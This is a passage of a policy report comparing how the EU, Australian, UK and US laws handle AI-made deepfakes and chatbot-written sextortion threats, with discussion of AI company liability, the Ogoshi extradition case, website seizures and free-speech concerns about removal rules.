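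The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but a blackmailer is unlikely to comply. The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a chatbot built to deceive people into sending pictures, but it is a poor fit for a general chatbot that drafted one message.

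Australia relies more on a regulator. Its Online Safety Act 2021 prohibits posting an intimate image of someone without consent or threatening to do so, and it covers altered images. The eSafety Commissioner can seek civil penalties against the person responsible and order a platform to remove an image, usually within 24 hours. She can also compel companies to explain how they deal with abuse, and she used this power to produce the reports on sextortion. A 2024 industry standard also requires sites that distribute models and some generative AI services to take steps to prevent CSAM.

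The Australian approach has an advantage for victims because the regulator can act without a criminal trial. But a fine is hard to collect from an anonymous blackmailer overseas.

### Who is responsible if AI wrote the threat?

An offender who sends a threat is responsible for it, whether he wrote it, copied it or had a chatbot write it. The AI company's responsibility is harder to determine because the company may not know what the user did with the text.

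| Law | Fabricated image | Threat never carried out | AI service that only wrote the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Yes, if it looks real | Yes | No specific rule |
| England and Wales, threat offence | Yes | Yes, even if no image exists | No specific rule |
| UK offence on image generators (not in force in August 2026) | Covers tools for child abuse images | Not relevant | No |
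| EU directive of 2024 | Yes for apparent sexual activity, less clear for a simple nude | Yes, if meant to coerce | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure required | Not relevant | Possibly, if someone built the system to manipulate people |
| Australian Online Safety Act | Yes | Yes | No specific rule |

The threat offences require a person to make a threat with some intention or recklessness about its effect, so they don't cover a company that unknowingly supplied a paragraph of text. General criminal laws on helping an offender usually require the helper to know about the crime. A person who sold a chatbot specifically for sextortion would be in a much weaker legal position than a large developer whose safeguards had failed.

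Britain may come closest to a duty that covers text. According to uktech.news, the 2026 Act requires AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content. However, its examples are sexual deepfakes and CSAM, and the recipient of a blackmail message may never have used the chatbot that wrote it.

Victims may also try to hold AI companies liable in civil court. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) describe lawsuits against Elon Musk's company xAI by people who say it is liable for sexualised images of them that its chatbot Grok produced. xAI has in turn sued one of Grok's users. Police have arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC.

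A victim would find it harder to win a claim against an AI company over text its system wrote than over a fake nude it made. A fake nude is harmful in itself, while a flirtatious message becomes part of a crime only because of what the sender does next. The victim would also have to show that a model wrote the message, which is rarely possible from the text alone.

A law could require a company with good evidence that an account is extorting people to close the account, keep the records and tell the police. Large developers already do some of this for child victims, and a legal duty could extend it to adults and to companies that do less. This would be better than making developers liable for every message, which would push them to refuse ordinary requests for help with dating.

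The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in Congress, would also give American victims a clearer right to sue the people who abuse them. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, the US campaign group NCOSE asks supporters to press the House of Representatives to pass it. A right to sue is most useful against a former partner or a classmate, since few victims could identify a blackmailer abroad, let alone collect damages from him.

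### Prosecuting offenders in other countries

The best-known Nigerian case took about two and a half years from the victim's death to sentencing. In March 2022, a 17-year-old boy in Michigan died by suicide after a blackmailer posing as a girl threatened to expose him. American investigators traced the account to Lagos, and the Nigerian authorities arrested two brothers, Samuel and Samson Ogoshi. Nigeria extradited them in August 2023. They pleaded guilty in April 2024 to conspiring to sexually exploit teenage boys, and that September a federal judge sentenced each to 17 and a half years in prison.

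The case shows that distance doesn't always protect an offender. But it involved a death, so both governments had a strong reason to spend time on it. A boy's unreported loss of $200 is unlikely to lead to an international investigation.

Most offenders escape because the police never learn who they are. They hide behind false accounts, encrypted chats and other people's payment accounts, and records may be deleted before investigators request them. Even after identifying a suspect abroad, the police need that country to arrest him and its courts to approve extradition, and in the meantime someone else can start using the same script.

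Closing a website can be quicker than finding every user. In October 2026, the FBI and French authorities seized two sites that carried CSAM and AI-made deepfakes, and French police arrested a 25-year-old suspected administrator. Some of the videos appeared to have been recorded or stolen from girls' activity on services such as Snapchat and TikTok, according to *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026). In June, American authorities had seized sites that published fake nudes of famous women (*Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, TechSpot, 2026). Seizures make images harder to find and sell, but they don't stop blackmailers who send pictures through private messages.

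Some leaders of groups that coerce children live in the United States, where they can easily be brought to court. A 21-year-old from North Carolina pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to sexually exploit a child, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty* (2026). Prosecuting a leader may disrupt a network more than arresting a beginner who bought a script, unless other members take over.

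### Wrongful removal, privacy and free speech

Cole reports that free-speech advocates fear people will misuse the 48-hour rule to censor lawful material. A politician could claim that an embarrassing but lawful picture was an intimate image, or a rival could report an adult performer's work. The Act protects a platform from liability if it mistakenly removes something in good faith, but keeping an unlawful image could lead to a large penalty, so a cautious company will remove doubtful pictures. The Act also gives the person who posted an image no procedure for objecting.

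Supporters can reply that a platform can restore a lawful picture later, but a victim can't recall copies of a nude that thousands of people have saved. A removal request must also include a signature and a good-faith statement. These are sound reasons to keep the deadline, but they don't justify the lack of an appeal. Congress could add an appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests without slowing the first removal.

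The privacy objection is strongest for encrypted messages, which a company can't search on its own servers for copies of a reported picture. The American duty covers only published images and "known identical copies", so companies have a good argument that they needn't scan everyone's messages. But the Act doesn't explicitly exempt encrypted services. Adding an exemption would remove the uncertainty, but an offender could then keep forwarding a picture on those services unless a recipient reported him.

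Bans on AI tools raise a different free-speech problem. Minnesota has passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026) calls the apps harmful and says people should shun those who misuse them, but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Lawmakers could reduce the constitutional risk by banning services designed to make intimate images of real people without their consent, but not general software that can also edit photographs.

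In August 2026, a federal appeals court found that the US Constitution protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they show no real child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing the material. The ruling gives blackmailers little protection, because their scheme depends on threatening to show someone an image that resembles a real person.
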